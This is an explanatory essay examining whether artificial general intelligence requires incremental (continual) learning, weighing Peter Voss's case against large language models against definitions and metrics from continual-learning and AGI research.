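# Incremental learning as a requirement for artificial general intelligence

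## The claim and the systems it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability, able to take up accountancy or organic chemistry and do it about as well as a competent person. People disagree about what would qualify as AGI and whether any such system exists. One long-running argument is over whether AGI must learn as humans do, acquiring knowledge bit by bit from experience, keeping it and building on it. This is called incremental learning or, in most of the machine-learning literature, continual learning. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not learn this way. A company trains a model on an enormous body of text, stops the training, and then lets people use the result. Some researchers conclude that these models cannot become AGI, however capable they get. Others answer that a model can pick up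 what it needs from the text it is given or from notes it keeps, and that a test of intelligence should look at what a system can do, regardless of how it works.

The best-known version of the claim comes from Peter Voss's *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*. Voss defines AGI as a computer system that can "learn incrementally, in real time, by itself" and so come to reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can, including discovering new knowledge. He argues that LLMs fail this definition because they are pretrained and because they are transformers. A pretrained model is "read-only at runtime", and its makers can update it only through another long, expensive round of training. The transformer, the design that most language models share, relies on backpropagation, the standard procedure for correcting a network's errors, which Voss says requires training in large batches. Since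 LLMs cannot learn while they work, he concludes that they are not on the path to AGI. The essay also criticizes LLMs for making things up and for their opacity, cost and need for human supervision, but a reader could accept those criticisms and still reject the argument about learning.

Voss sells an alternative through Aigo, where he is chief executive and chief scientist. According to a podcast by the chipmaker Intel, 1-800-Flowers uses Aigo's chatbot platform. His essay ends by recommending the firm's architecture as the direct path to AGI. In *The Secret is Out*, he describes a team of 12, claims more than $100 million in revenue from earlier commercial versions, and says he is looking for a strategic partner. By his account, the current system has the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old child. FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), a notice for a talk, shows that he was still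 making the case in February 2026. His commercial interest is a reason to check the premises with some care, but it doesn't count against the argument itself.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), takes a similar view and credits LLMs with roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The investment firm Sequoia Capital reports this on its podcast page, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

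### Two theses

Voss's conclusion joins two claims that can come apart:

1. Incremental learning is necessary for AGI. No system that lacks it is an AGI.
2. Systems that lack incremental learning are off the path to AGI. Developing them further will not lead there.

A necessary condition is something a thing cannot do without, though having it may not be enough. A house needs a roof, but a bus shelter has one too. A structure without a roof is not a finished house, but it may become one if someone can add a roof. Someone can therefore accept the first thesis and reject the second, by holding that language models fall short of AGI today because they lack incremental learning, but that someone could add it later. To get from the first thesis to the second, Voss needs the further premise that nobody can add incremental learning to systems of this kind, which he asserts. Applying either thesis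 to language models also requires the factual premise that they do not learn incrementally when in use, and whether that is true depends on what counts as learning.

The first thesis is true by definition for Voss, because he includes incremental learning in the meaning of "AGI". He says at the outset that the validity of his statement hinges on the definition, and an opponent can simply choose another one. His definition covers both how a system acquires its abilities and what it can then do. If a system could do everything in the second part without meeting the first, the demand for incremental learning would be a stipulation, and a fairly uninteresting one. The thesis is worth arguing about as a claim that general competence itself requires incremental learning, perhaps because real work keeps presenting things that nobody could have learned in advance.

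In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. If the first thesis is right, no benchmark score can show that a system is AGI if it does not learn incrementally. The second thesis affects where research money should go. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests for AI, once said that OpenAI had set progress toward AGI back by five to ten years, because language models drew funding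 away from other approaches. Afifi-Sabet repeated the remark in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but it is an old one, and Astra has since scored 62.7% under standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize's test of navigating unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

### From the 2002 essay to language models

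The argument is older than the systems it is now used against. When Voss (2002) first set it out in *Essentials of general intelligence*, he was arguing against expert systems, which were hand-built databases of knowledge, and neural networks that engineers trained for a single job. He wrote that the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire and improve knowledge and skills, and that having a lot of them is no sign of it. He conceded that, other things being equal, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it able to learn language and direct air traffic. He also made the complaint about learning in nearly its present form, that many AI systems do all their learning "in batch mode" and often cannot adapt beyond their first training data unless someone reprograms or retrains them.

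One test Voss planned for his own prototype illustrates what he wanted instead. A program would watch a building's video screens and alarm panels. It would learn what is normal by observing, learn to recognise minor disturbances from samples that a person showed it, and treat everything else as serious. If the building changed or the program was moved to another one, it would adapt by watching for a further period. Voss believed that the hardware and software of 2002 were adequate for practical AGI, given the right design. Practical AGI has not been achieved so far, which he attributes mostly to too few people and too little money being devoted to the right approach.

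Voss wrote the essay as a chapter for a book that helped to give the field its name. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) says that he and two fellow contributors, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, coined "artificial general intelligence" in 2002 for the book's title. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, when writing about automated military production, according to finanzen.at's investment news item *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived. Here's How to Invest* (2026). Voss says his definition matches what the three had in mind, which is evidence of what they meant by the term, though people need not use it that way now.

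The 2023 paper turned the old distinction on language models. Its central table contrasts two kinds of intelligence:

| | External, fixed | Internal, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Having or coding knowledge and skills | Acquiring or learning them |
| Abilities | Domain-specific and relatively fixed | General, cumulative, sensitive to context |
| Source of improvement | Outsiders start it | The system's own experience |

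An encyclopedia would be an extreme case of the left-hand column, because it contains more facts than any student but cannot acquire new ones. Voss and Jovanović place GPT systems near that extreme, since these systems have almost all of their knowledge before anyone uses them. Their companion paper, *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), says that acquiring knowledge matters much more for the design of an AGI than having it, and objects that the vectors in a language model (the lists of numbers that stand for words and meanings) do not change while people use it. The objection is right about the vectors the model stores, but not about the temporary ones it computes for each passage it reads.

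The companion paper also reports a test from August 2023, in which Aigo gave 419 simple statements to its own system, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and then asked 737 questions. Some statements corrected earlier ones (Tina wants a dog and a cat; actually, Tina only wants a cat). Aigo's system scored 88.89%, Claude 2 scored 35.33%, and GPT-4, which the paper describes as unable to perform the test, scored below 1%. This is weak evidence for a claim about language models in general. Aigo tested its own product, although the same paper recommends that an outside party develop such benchmarks. The version of GPT-4 it used could take in only about 8,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time, and the statements, questions and answers together probably exceeded that. Claude 2 could take in 100,000, so this limit does not explain its poor score. Both models are long out of date.

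### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic operations. It takes in text, converted to numbers, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The network's weights are the numbers it uses to do this conversion and arithmetic, and a mid-sized model has tens of billions of them. The weights hold everything the model has learned, and there is no separate list of facts that an engineer could edit.

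The weights start out more or less random. In pretraining, the developer runs passages from a vast store of text through the network and has it predict each next token. Say the passage reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 2.3. A probability of 0.5 would have brought the loss down to about 0.7, and certainty to zero. Backpropagation works out how much the loss *L* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly, and the training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

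*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. In practice the program averages the error over a batch of many passages before each step, which is why this is called "batch training", and repeats the procedure an enormous number of times. Voss, in *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI*, says that current models train on 10 trillion words or more, and that a single run takes weeks or months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Christopher Kanan, in an interview with the University of Rochester, estimates that a person would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read all the human writing available online, which is essentially what these models train on.

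Voss overstates the limits of backpropagation here. The formula works just as well on a single passage as on a large batch, so backpropagation does not by itself rule out learning one fact at a time. The more serious obstacle, which Voss also raises, is that new training can damage what a network has already learned.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further, for example on sample conversations. They usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. All these stages change the weights. The developer then stops training, tests the model and releases it, either on the company's servers or by publishing the weights for download. From that point the model is frozen, and everyone who uses that version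 uses the same weights.

Suppose someone tells a model that her dog is called Biscuit and, ten messages later, asks what to engrave on the dog's collar. The model can suggest "Biscuit" because the software feeds it the whole conversation again at every turn, including the sentence about the dog. The context window is the limit on how much a model can take into account at one time, and it can run to hundreds of thousands of words. A model can also pick up more than facts from the conversation, such as how to copy an unfamiliar format from two examples or avoid a mistake the user has pointed out. Researchers call this in-context learning. A new conversation starts with an empty window, so the model no longer has the dog's name.

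Using a model doesn't change its weights because it involves only the forward half of the training procedure, which computes a prediction from the input. Nothing compares the prediction with a correct answer, so there is no loss to reduce and no step that updates the weights. Many chatbots have a memory feature, but it typically works by saving a note ("dog: Biscuit") to a file and pasting the note into the window next time, which leaves the model unchanged. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* also makes the point that neither the documents people give a model nor the preferences they ask it to remember become part of it. Developers do release new versions with more recent knowledge, but Voss regards this as discarding a model and replacing it, rather than as a model learning.

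Companies currently run these models with frozen weights, but researchers are trying out alternatives. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method from Google Research, published in October 2026, in which a model periodically goes offline and moves what it picked up in use into its weights. In the preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu et al. (2026) report that an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself and gained 6.6 percentage points on maths problems it had not seen. According to the abstract, accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions. However, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model submitted an edit in only three of the eight sessions, and that every session began from the original weights, so none built on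 earlier gains. The newspaper found no independent replication.

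## What counts as incremental learning

The self-editing model that Liu and colleagues tested may or may not count as learning incrementally, depending on whether the term requires a change in the weights, a lasting gain, or both. Researchers have several names for learning over time, and they often use them interchangeably or give one name several meanings.

### Five names for learning over time

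Batch and online learning differ in how much old data the learner can revisit. A batch learner has all its data and can go through it repeatedly. In the strictest kind of online learning, the learner receives one item at a time and updates itself using only that item and its current state. A running average can be updated this way, because the old average and the number of measurements so far are enough to include a new measurement, but a median can't, because finding the new one may require going back to the old measurements. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues treat batch and online learning as two ends of a scale in *Cumulative Learning*, with learners that can revisit some of their old data in between. They use "incremental" as another word for "online".

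Continual and lifelong learning usually refer to learning a series of tasks whose number isn't known in advance. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) uses "continual", "lifelong" and "non-stationary" interchangeably to describe reinforcement learning of this kind. Such learning has no final end, but it can stop for long periods. Thórisson and colleagues give the example of a system that learns only when it meets a surprise or an inconsistency, and otherwise applies what it knows. They also point out that many lifelong learners study each new task in one batch, so they learn incrementally from task to task but not within a task.

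Cumulative learning, the term that Thórisson and colleagues prefer, is the most demanding of the five. A cumulative learner has a single body of knowledge and keeps working new information into it, whether or not the new information agrees with the old. It corrects mistakes, generalises where it can, and has no separate training phase. It doesn't need to be told where one task ends and another begins, which is often unclear in real life. For example, playing tennis against Rafael Nadal and playing against Roger Federer could count as one task or two, and it's also unclear whether squash is a separate task. Thórisson and colleagues say that their own systems, NARS and AERA, demonstrate some steps in this direction.

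In their review *Towards Incremental Learning in Large Language Models*, Jovanovic and Voss (2024) use "incremental" in two senses. They define incremental learning as adapting immediately to a continuous flow of input, without waiting for periodic retraining. Because they find no method for language models that does this, they widen the term to include periodic updates in batches. They conclude that none of the methods updates incrementally in real time, yet their comparison rates several "High" for "real-time adaptability", including mixtures of experts (networks divided into specialised parts). The rating measures how promptly a method adapts to unfamiliar data or tasks, so a method could rate highly by adapting promptly once someone starts the training, even if it doesn't learn while people are using it.

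A mathematical definition does not settle the matter either. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a continual learner as an agent that never stops searching. An agent here is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. To apply the definition, one chooses a set of base agents, called a basis, and describes the agent as switching among them as its experience grows. The agent is a continual learner relative to that basis if no course of events would make it settle on one base agent for good. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights can serve as a base agent, and training moves the network from one to the next.

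Whether a system counts as a continual learner can depend on the choice of basis. One example is a language model with frozen weights in a conversation that never ends. If the base agents are the possible settings of the weights, the model always remains the same base agent and is not a continual learner. If they are agents that respond only to the latest message, the model is a continual learner as long as its replies keep depending on earlier messages too, because it then never settles on any base agent. But a program that answers every message by repeating the one before it also counts as a continual learner on this basis, which suggests that the basis is too permissive. Abel and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the basis and suspect that any definition of continual learning needs some arbitrary reference point. They add that in practice a system's design and hardware limits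 usually suggest one. In the argument over language models, however, people disagree about which basis to use, with critics looking for changes in the weights and defenders looking for changes in what the model does.

### Six conditions

It is clearer to split the requirement into parts. People who call for incremental learning ask for some or all of the following:

1. The system learns during use, while it is doing its work.
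2. It can learn from a small amount of experience, such as a single correction or a few examples.
3. It learns without a human running the process by, for instance, collecting the data and starting the training.
4. What it learns lasts.
5. It integrates what it learns with what it already knew.
6. Its old abilities survive.

A system can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others. Suppose a new accountant learns that her firm's financial year now ends in June. A year later she can still state this, so what she learned has lasted. But if she has booked the annual audit for January because she never connected the new date with the audit, she has not integrated it.

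Voss requires all six. The first three are in his definition of AGI, and the others appear in his objections to the usual workarounds. One workaround is to give a model a very large context window. Another is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. Voss says that the model cannot reliably use material in the context window because it is not properly integrated or structured, and that neither workaround updates the core model systematically or permanently. He objects to fine-tuning because it can damage old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

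The requirement that learning change the core model goes beyond the six conditions, since a system might in principle meet all six while storing what it learns elsewhere. Jovanovic and Voss also distinguish updates to the core model from updates to external systems. They want immediate learning that preserves existing abilities, and they fault in-context methods for not retaining what they learn. They are less explicit about whether a human may run the process than Voss is in his essay.

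Thórisson and colleagues also ask for all six, with two sensible qualifications. First, their learner can accept explicit teaching, so learning without a human in charge can still involve a teacher. Second, it should forget what is least useful, because memory and computing speed are finite, and a learner that kept everything would eventually break down or need a human to step in. It can keep old abilities even if it loses many old details. Unlike Voss, they say they are interested mainly in characteristics that an outsider can measure, and less in the method of learning, though they do insist on a single unified body of knowledge.

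Other definitions are much less demanding. Abel and colleagues require only that the search never stop, so an agent that forgot everything each night and started over could qualify. The survey *Incremental Learning Methodologies for Addressing Catastrophic Forgetting* describes avoiding such forgetting as the main objective of incremental learning, and so emphasizes the sixth condition almost exclusively. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls that framing incomplete and defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes.

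### How to measure gains and losses

That paper also provides a formal version of the problem that does not favour one kind of learning over another. A learner goes through a series of stages in a fixed order, and each stage supplies some training data and a test. Write *θ*(*k*) for the state of the whole system after stage *k*, and *D*(*k*) for the training data of that stage. Then:

*θ*(*k*) = *U*[*θ*(*k* − 1), *D*(*k*)]

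The starting point, *θ*(0), is the unmodified base model. The update rule, *U*, may differ from stage to stage, and the paper doesn't restrict what it does. It can change the weights, rewrite the instructions that come before every conversation, read from or write to an external memory, or do nothing. Every method gets the same amount of compute at each stage to keep comparisons fair.

Where a system stores a change does not determine how long the change lasts, as two methods compared in the paper show. ACE keeps a written playbook of advice, which it edits and carries over from stage to stage without changing the weights. In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input and resets them before the next. A test for weight changes would therefore count In-place TTT's temporary adjustments as learning, but not ACE's lasting edits to its playbook.

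The paper's view of how the world changes also complicates the idea that old knowledge should survive. A system may meet a new field, a slow trend within a familiar one, or a single fact that has changed. It may also change the world itself, for example by renaming an email label that it will need later. With a slow trend, the system should keep what stays true from year to year and ignore the noise. When a single fact changes, it should overwrite that belief and leave the rest alone. A learner that forgot nothing would still fail here if it never gave up an old answer.

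The researchers test the system on every task after every stage. They write *R*(*i*, *j*) for its accuracy on task *j* after stage *i*, with row 0 for the base model. In the invented example below, a model learns to process invoices, then tax returns, then contracts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | Invoices | Tax returns | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (row 0) | 40 | 30 | 50 |
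| After training on invoices (row 1) | 80 | 42 | 48 |
| After training on tax returns (row 2) | 70 | 75 | 56 |
| After training on contracts (row 3) | 60 | 71 | 85 |

Two summary numbers come from such a table. Backward transfer is the effect of learning a new task on performance at an old one, and forward transfer is the effect of learning a task on performance at a later one, as *Rethinking Continual Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2019) puts it in slightly more formal terms. For *K* tasks, the 2026 paper calculates backward transfer as:

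BWT = 1/(*K* − 1) × the sum of [*R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*)] for *k* = 1 to *K* − 1

This compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the model trained on it. Invoices fell from 80 to 60 and tax returns from 75 to 71, so backward transfer is (−20 − 4)/2 = −12 points. The formula for forward transfer is:

FWT = 1/(*K* − 1) × the sum of [*R*(*k* − 1, *k*) − *R*(0, *k*)] for *k* = 2 to *K*

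Forward transfer compares the model's score on each later task, just before it trains on that task, with the base model's score. Training on invoices raised the score on tax returns from 30 to 42. By the time the model was about to train on contracts, its contracts score had risen from 50 to 56. Forward transfer is the average of these gains, (12 + 6)/2 = +9 points.

The invented loss of 12 points is mild compared with some published results. *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) reports backward transfer of about −46 points for plain fine-tuning on the task-incremental version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In this version, the network is told which task each picture belongs to and chooses only among that task's classes. In the class-incremental version, where the network must choose among all the classes it has met, backward transfer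 was about −96 points, close to the worst possible. Measured forgetting therefore depends heavily on how much the network is told about the task. Backward transfer can also be positive. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) report a method whose later training improved its performance on earlier tasks in CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes.

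A good backward transfer score does not by itself show that a system learns. If the update rule does nothing, every row of the table is the same as row 0, and backward and forward transfer are both exactly zero. This frozen model would score higher on backward transfer than the model in the invented example (0 versus −12) without having learned anything. An evaluation also needs the scores immediately after training on each task (80, 75 and 85 in the example), which show whether the model learned the task.

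Forward transfer also has more than one formula. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) takes the score just after training on a task and subtracts the score of a separate model trained on that task alone. If separate models reached 72 on tax returns and 88 on contracts, forward transfer in the example would be [(75 − 72) + (85 − 88)]/2 = 0, instead of +9. Both figures are correct, because the earlier training gave the model a head start on the new tasks but made no difference, on average, to its scores once it had trained on them.

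These measures mainly assess whether learning lasts, whether the system keeps its old abilities and, for forward transfer, whether knowledge from one task helps with another. They do not show whether the system learned during use or whether a human ran the process.

### Five learners

Suppose that a manager explains a new refund rule to five learners on Monday morning. The first is a model that its developer retrains every quarter on records of conversations like this one. The second is a model whose weights an automatic program updates every night from the day's work. The third is a model that writes the rule in a file it can read later. The fourth is a model that applies the rule correctly for the rest of a long conversation but saves nothing. The fifth is a person who studies the rule and remembers it after a night's sleep. None of the models has any other way of learning.

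| | Learns during use | From little experience | Without a human running it | Lasts | Integrated with old knowledge | Old abilities survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining | No | No | No | Yes | Largely | Usually, if the developer checks |
| Nightly weight updates | No, but within a day | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Possibly | At risk |
| Notes in a file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps the file | Only when it reads the note | Mostly |
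| Long conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | For the time being | Mostly |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |

Some of these entries are debatable. The nightly model fails the first condition if "during use" means that the weights must change while the model is working. But people probably consolidate some memories while they sleep, and we still say they learn on the job. The more important difference in practice is that the nightly model can't apply the refund rule on Monday afternoon, as the person can. If it also had an ordinary context window, it could apply the rule that afternoon, at least until the conversation ended.

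The model with the file can combine the refund rule with everything in its weights whenever the note is in its context. When the note is absent, the rest of the model's knowledge is unchanged. A model can still lose old abilities when its weights don't change. Bad notes can mislead it, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports that some methods that changed only the written instructions lost much of what they had gained on earlier tasks. The answers in that row also depend on whether the file counts as part of the learner, and someone who says it doesn't will put "No" in most of them.

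"It cannot learn incrementally" could therefore mean several things. If the claim is about the quarterly model, it may mean that the model learns too slowly and needs engineers to do it. If it is about the model in the long conversation, it can only sensibly mean that the learning doesn't last, because that model learns faster than either of the two whose weights change. These problems need different remedies, and fixing one may not fix the other. For example, a shorter retraining cycle would not help a model that loses the refund rule when a conversation ends on Monday and needs it again an hour later.

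A model might also combine the cases by keeping notes during the day and training on them at night. It could then apply the refund rule on Monday and have it in its weights by Tuesday. If the training worked from a single note, connected the rule with what the model already knew about refunds, and damaged nothing else, the model would meet all six conditions and Voss's requirement that the core model change.

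## Definitions of AGI and the place each gives to learning

Whether an AGI must meet any of those six conditions depends first on what "AGI" means. Some definitions require learning, others list it as one ability among many, and a few leave it out. Voss argues that his definition is the original one because he helped coin the term.

### Who coined the term

He told Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg chose it together in 2002, after trying other ideas for their book's title. But Gubrud's 1997 paper had already used the phrase for systems at least as complex and fast as a human brain, which could gain general knowledge, reason with it, and work almost anywhere people would otherwise need a human mind. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote that definition and report that Legg came up with the phrase independently in 2001, for the book Goertzel was putting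 together. Legg co-wrote the paper and co-founded Google DeepMind, where his co-authors work, so this is partly his own account. But IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also says Goertzel took up the term at Legg's suggestion.

The two stories are compatible if Legg proposed the phrase and the other two agreed to it. When Voss's chapter appeared online in August 2002, the forthcoming book was called *Real AI*, and "artificial general intelligence" appeared only in the subtitle. It came out as *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin.

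The people who were there at the start did not agree on what AGI meant, so being among them wouldn't give Voss authority over the meaning. According to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field, around 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, and neither they nor the book's contributors had a consensus on how to define AGI or achieve it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel calls both "general" and "intelligence" problematic, since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is.

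### Definitions with learning built in

In a 2002 chapter, Voss describes general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything" and expects an AGI to improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. Expecting this self-improvement goes beyond the six conditions, since a person can learn a lot of accountancy without getting better at learning.

Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, which Burnell and colleagues also quote, is weaker. It requires systems to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, to be able to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and to be able to learn to solve problems that they did not know about "at the time of their creation". This rules out a system that learns nothing after its makers finish it. The definition doesn't specify how a system must learn or how long the learning must last, so a frozen language model that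 works out an unfamiliar kind of puzzle from three examples in its context window arguably meets the learning requirement. Voss cites the book containing this definition as the origin of the term "AGI", but his argument against language models does not obviously fit the definition.

Pei Wang, the computer scientist who created NARS, defines intelligence more strictly, as the capacity to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory and processing power, has to respond in real time, and must accept tasks that its designers did not foresee. It can therefore never know enough in advance, and has to keep revising its beliefs based on experience. A program that sorts a list of names perfectly is not intelligent in this sense, because its designers have already given it everything it needs. For Wang, learning is part of intelligence,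 so a system that cannot learn is not intelligent, however skilled it is.

François Chollet's 2019 essay *On the Measure of Intelligence* also puts learning at the centre, but does so by measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. A system scores higher if it reaches more skill on tasks that differ more from what it has met before, and lower if it needed more built-in knowledge or experience to get there. If two programs start with the same knowledge of chess and reach the same standard, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet doesn't measure skill alone because developers can raise it with enough training data. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, makes a similar complaint about today's models and says that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn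 much better.

However, a system can learn efficiently without retaining what it learns. A system that mastered any new game in five minutes and forgot it overnight could do very well on Chollet's measure. It would meet the condition about learning from little experience but fail the one about keeping what it learned. Voss and Chollet therefore ask for different things, though both say that current AI puts too much weight on skill and too little on learning.

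The forum post *Real AGI* offers a definition that sits close to Voss's, with continuous learning from ongoing experience as one of its requirements. The argument is that people can think about anything with some success, and that a system needs to learn as it goes in order to think about subjects outside its training data. The post then matches four kinds of human learning to parts that a system built around a language model might have:

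| Human learning | Counterpart in a language-model system |
|---|---|
| Working memory | The context window |
| Knowledge and habits | Updates to the weights from experience |
| Memory of particular events | A searchable store of text, "poorly implemented" so far |
| Learning from reward | Reinforcement learning from feedback during use |

According to the post, such systems had "one and a fraction" of the four in 2024. But it calls all four straightforward to implement and predicts that developers will add them soon after language models become useful. This position accepts that AGI requires incremental learning but holds that language models are still on the path to it. One commenter objected that such systems would also have to learn the connections between the parts, which would be a bottleneck.

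### Legg and Hutter's formula

A definition can also require learning without mentioning it. In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of what they called universal intelligence, which they summed up as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in *E*, of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π)

The symbols mean the following:

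- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action given everything the agent has seen, done and received so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- *V*(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
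- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight given to the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Two invented environments show how learning can raise an agent's score. Each is a box with two buttons, and the agent gets ten presses. In the first, each press of the left button gives a reward of 0.1 and the right button gives nothing. In the second, the rewards are swapped. If the shortest program for each environment is 10 bits long, each has a weight of 2^(−10), or about 0.00098. An agent that always presses left gets a total reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, which adds about 0.00098 to its score. An agent that starts with the left button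 and switches if it gets nothing receives 1 in the first and 0.9 in the second, which adds about 0.00186. The second agent adds nearly twice as much because it uses the result of one press to choose the next.

The agent is not told which environment it is in and must use the same rule in all of them. An agent that ignored its experience could do well only where its fixed habits happened to earn rewards. To score well across the whole set, an agent has to learn which environment it is in and what is rewarded there, and then act on that.

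The formula doesn't require the agent's rule to change, though. The rule π is fixed from the start, and all of the learning is in the history it takes as input. A language model with frozen weights fits this description as long as its context window holds the entire history. Once the window overflows, the model loses the early part of the history and scores lower in environments where that part matters. Such environments can be simple. "Whichever button gave a reward on the first press will give one again after a million presses" takes very few bits to specify, so the measure gives it a fair amount of weight. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore supports requiring lasting memory, but gives no reason to require that the memory be in the model's weights.

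The formula also cannot be applied exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an environment, and that program's length depends somewhat on the programming language. The formula is useful here mainly because it shows that a definition based only on performance, with no view about how minds should work, can still require a learner.

### Learning as one faculty among ten

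Most of the recent definitions of AGI list abilities. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) ranks systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "Competent AGI" would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Levels of AGI* includes learning new skills among those tasks and treats it as a prerequisite for generality.

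Burnell and colleagues give a more detailed account, which divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Learning includes forming concepts, associating events, learning from rewards and punishments, watching others, practising a skill, and picking up new languages. Memory covers keeping what has been learned and discarding information that is outdated or wrong. A system that goes on using an old fact after being told a new one has failed at learning, while one that uses the new fact but loses it a few days later has failed at memory.

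To assess a system, they would give it and a large sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions. The adults would be representative of the population, except that all would have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The result would be a profile showing the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty, with no overall score. A system above the human median in all ten would match at least half of the sample, while one below the median in any faculty would have a significant weakness.

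The framework scores what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. For memory, Burnell and colleagues say evaluators should look at how well a system keeps track of information over time, because psychologists' distinction between short-term and long-term memory describes mechanisms in human brains that AI systems may not share. They would also test the whole system, including built-in tools, so a file of notes could count as memory.

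Yet a footnote to the section on learning comes close to Voss's complaint. It says that many current systems learn only during training or in context, but that "for truly robust and adaptive behavior" they should be able to learn and retain new knowledge and skills over time, for example through a continuous learning process. These positions are consistent because DeepMind requires lasting learning as an ability but leaves open whether a system achieves it by changing its weights or in some other way. The paper also says that lagging behind humans in any one of the ten faculties would clearly show that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence. Lasting learning is therefore necessary on this account, even though it is only part of a long list.

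Google DeepMind develops language models, which could qualify as AGI under a definition that is neutral about mechanism. They would still have to demonstrate that they retain what they learn. The 2026 paper reports no results showing this, and it lists learning among the areas where existing tests have large gaps.

### A score of zero for long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors come from universities, companies and AI safety organisations, and include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. To make the definition measurable, they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from more than a century of test results. They use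 it to set out ten domains, each worth 10% of an overall AGI score, and they publish scores.

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
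| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but its storage score was no higher. The paper describes storage as the capability to continually learn new information. These scores are for 2025 models, not for GPT-6 Astra or its competitors.

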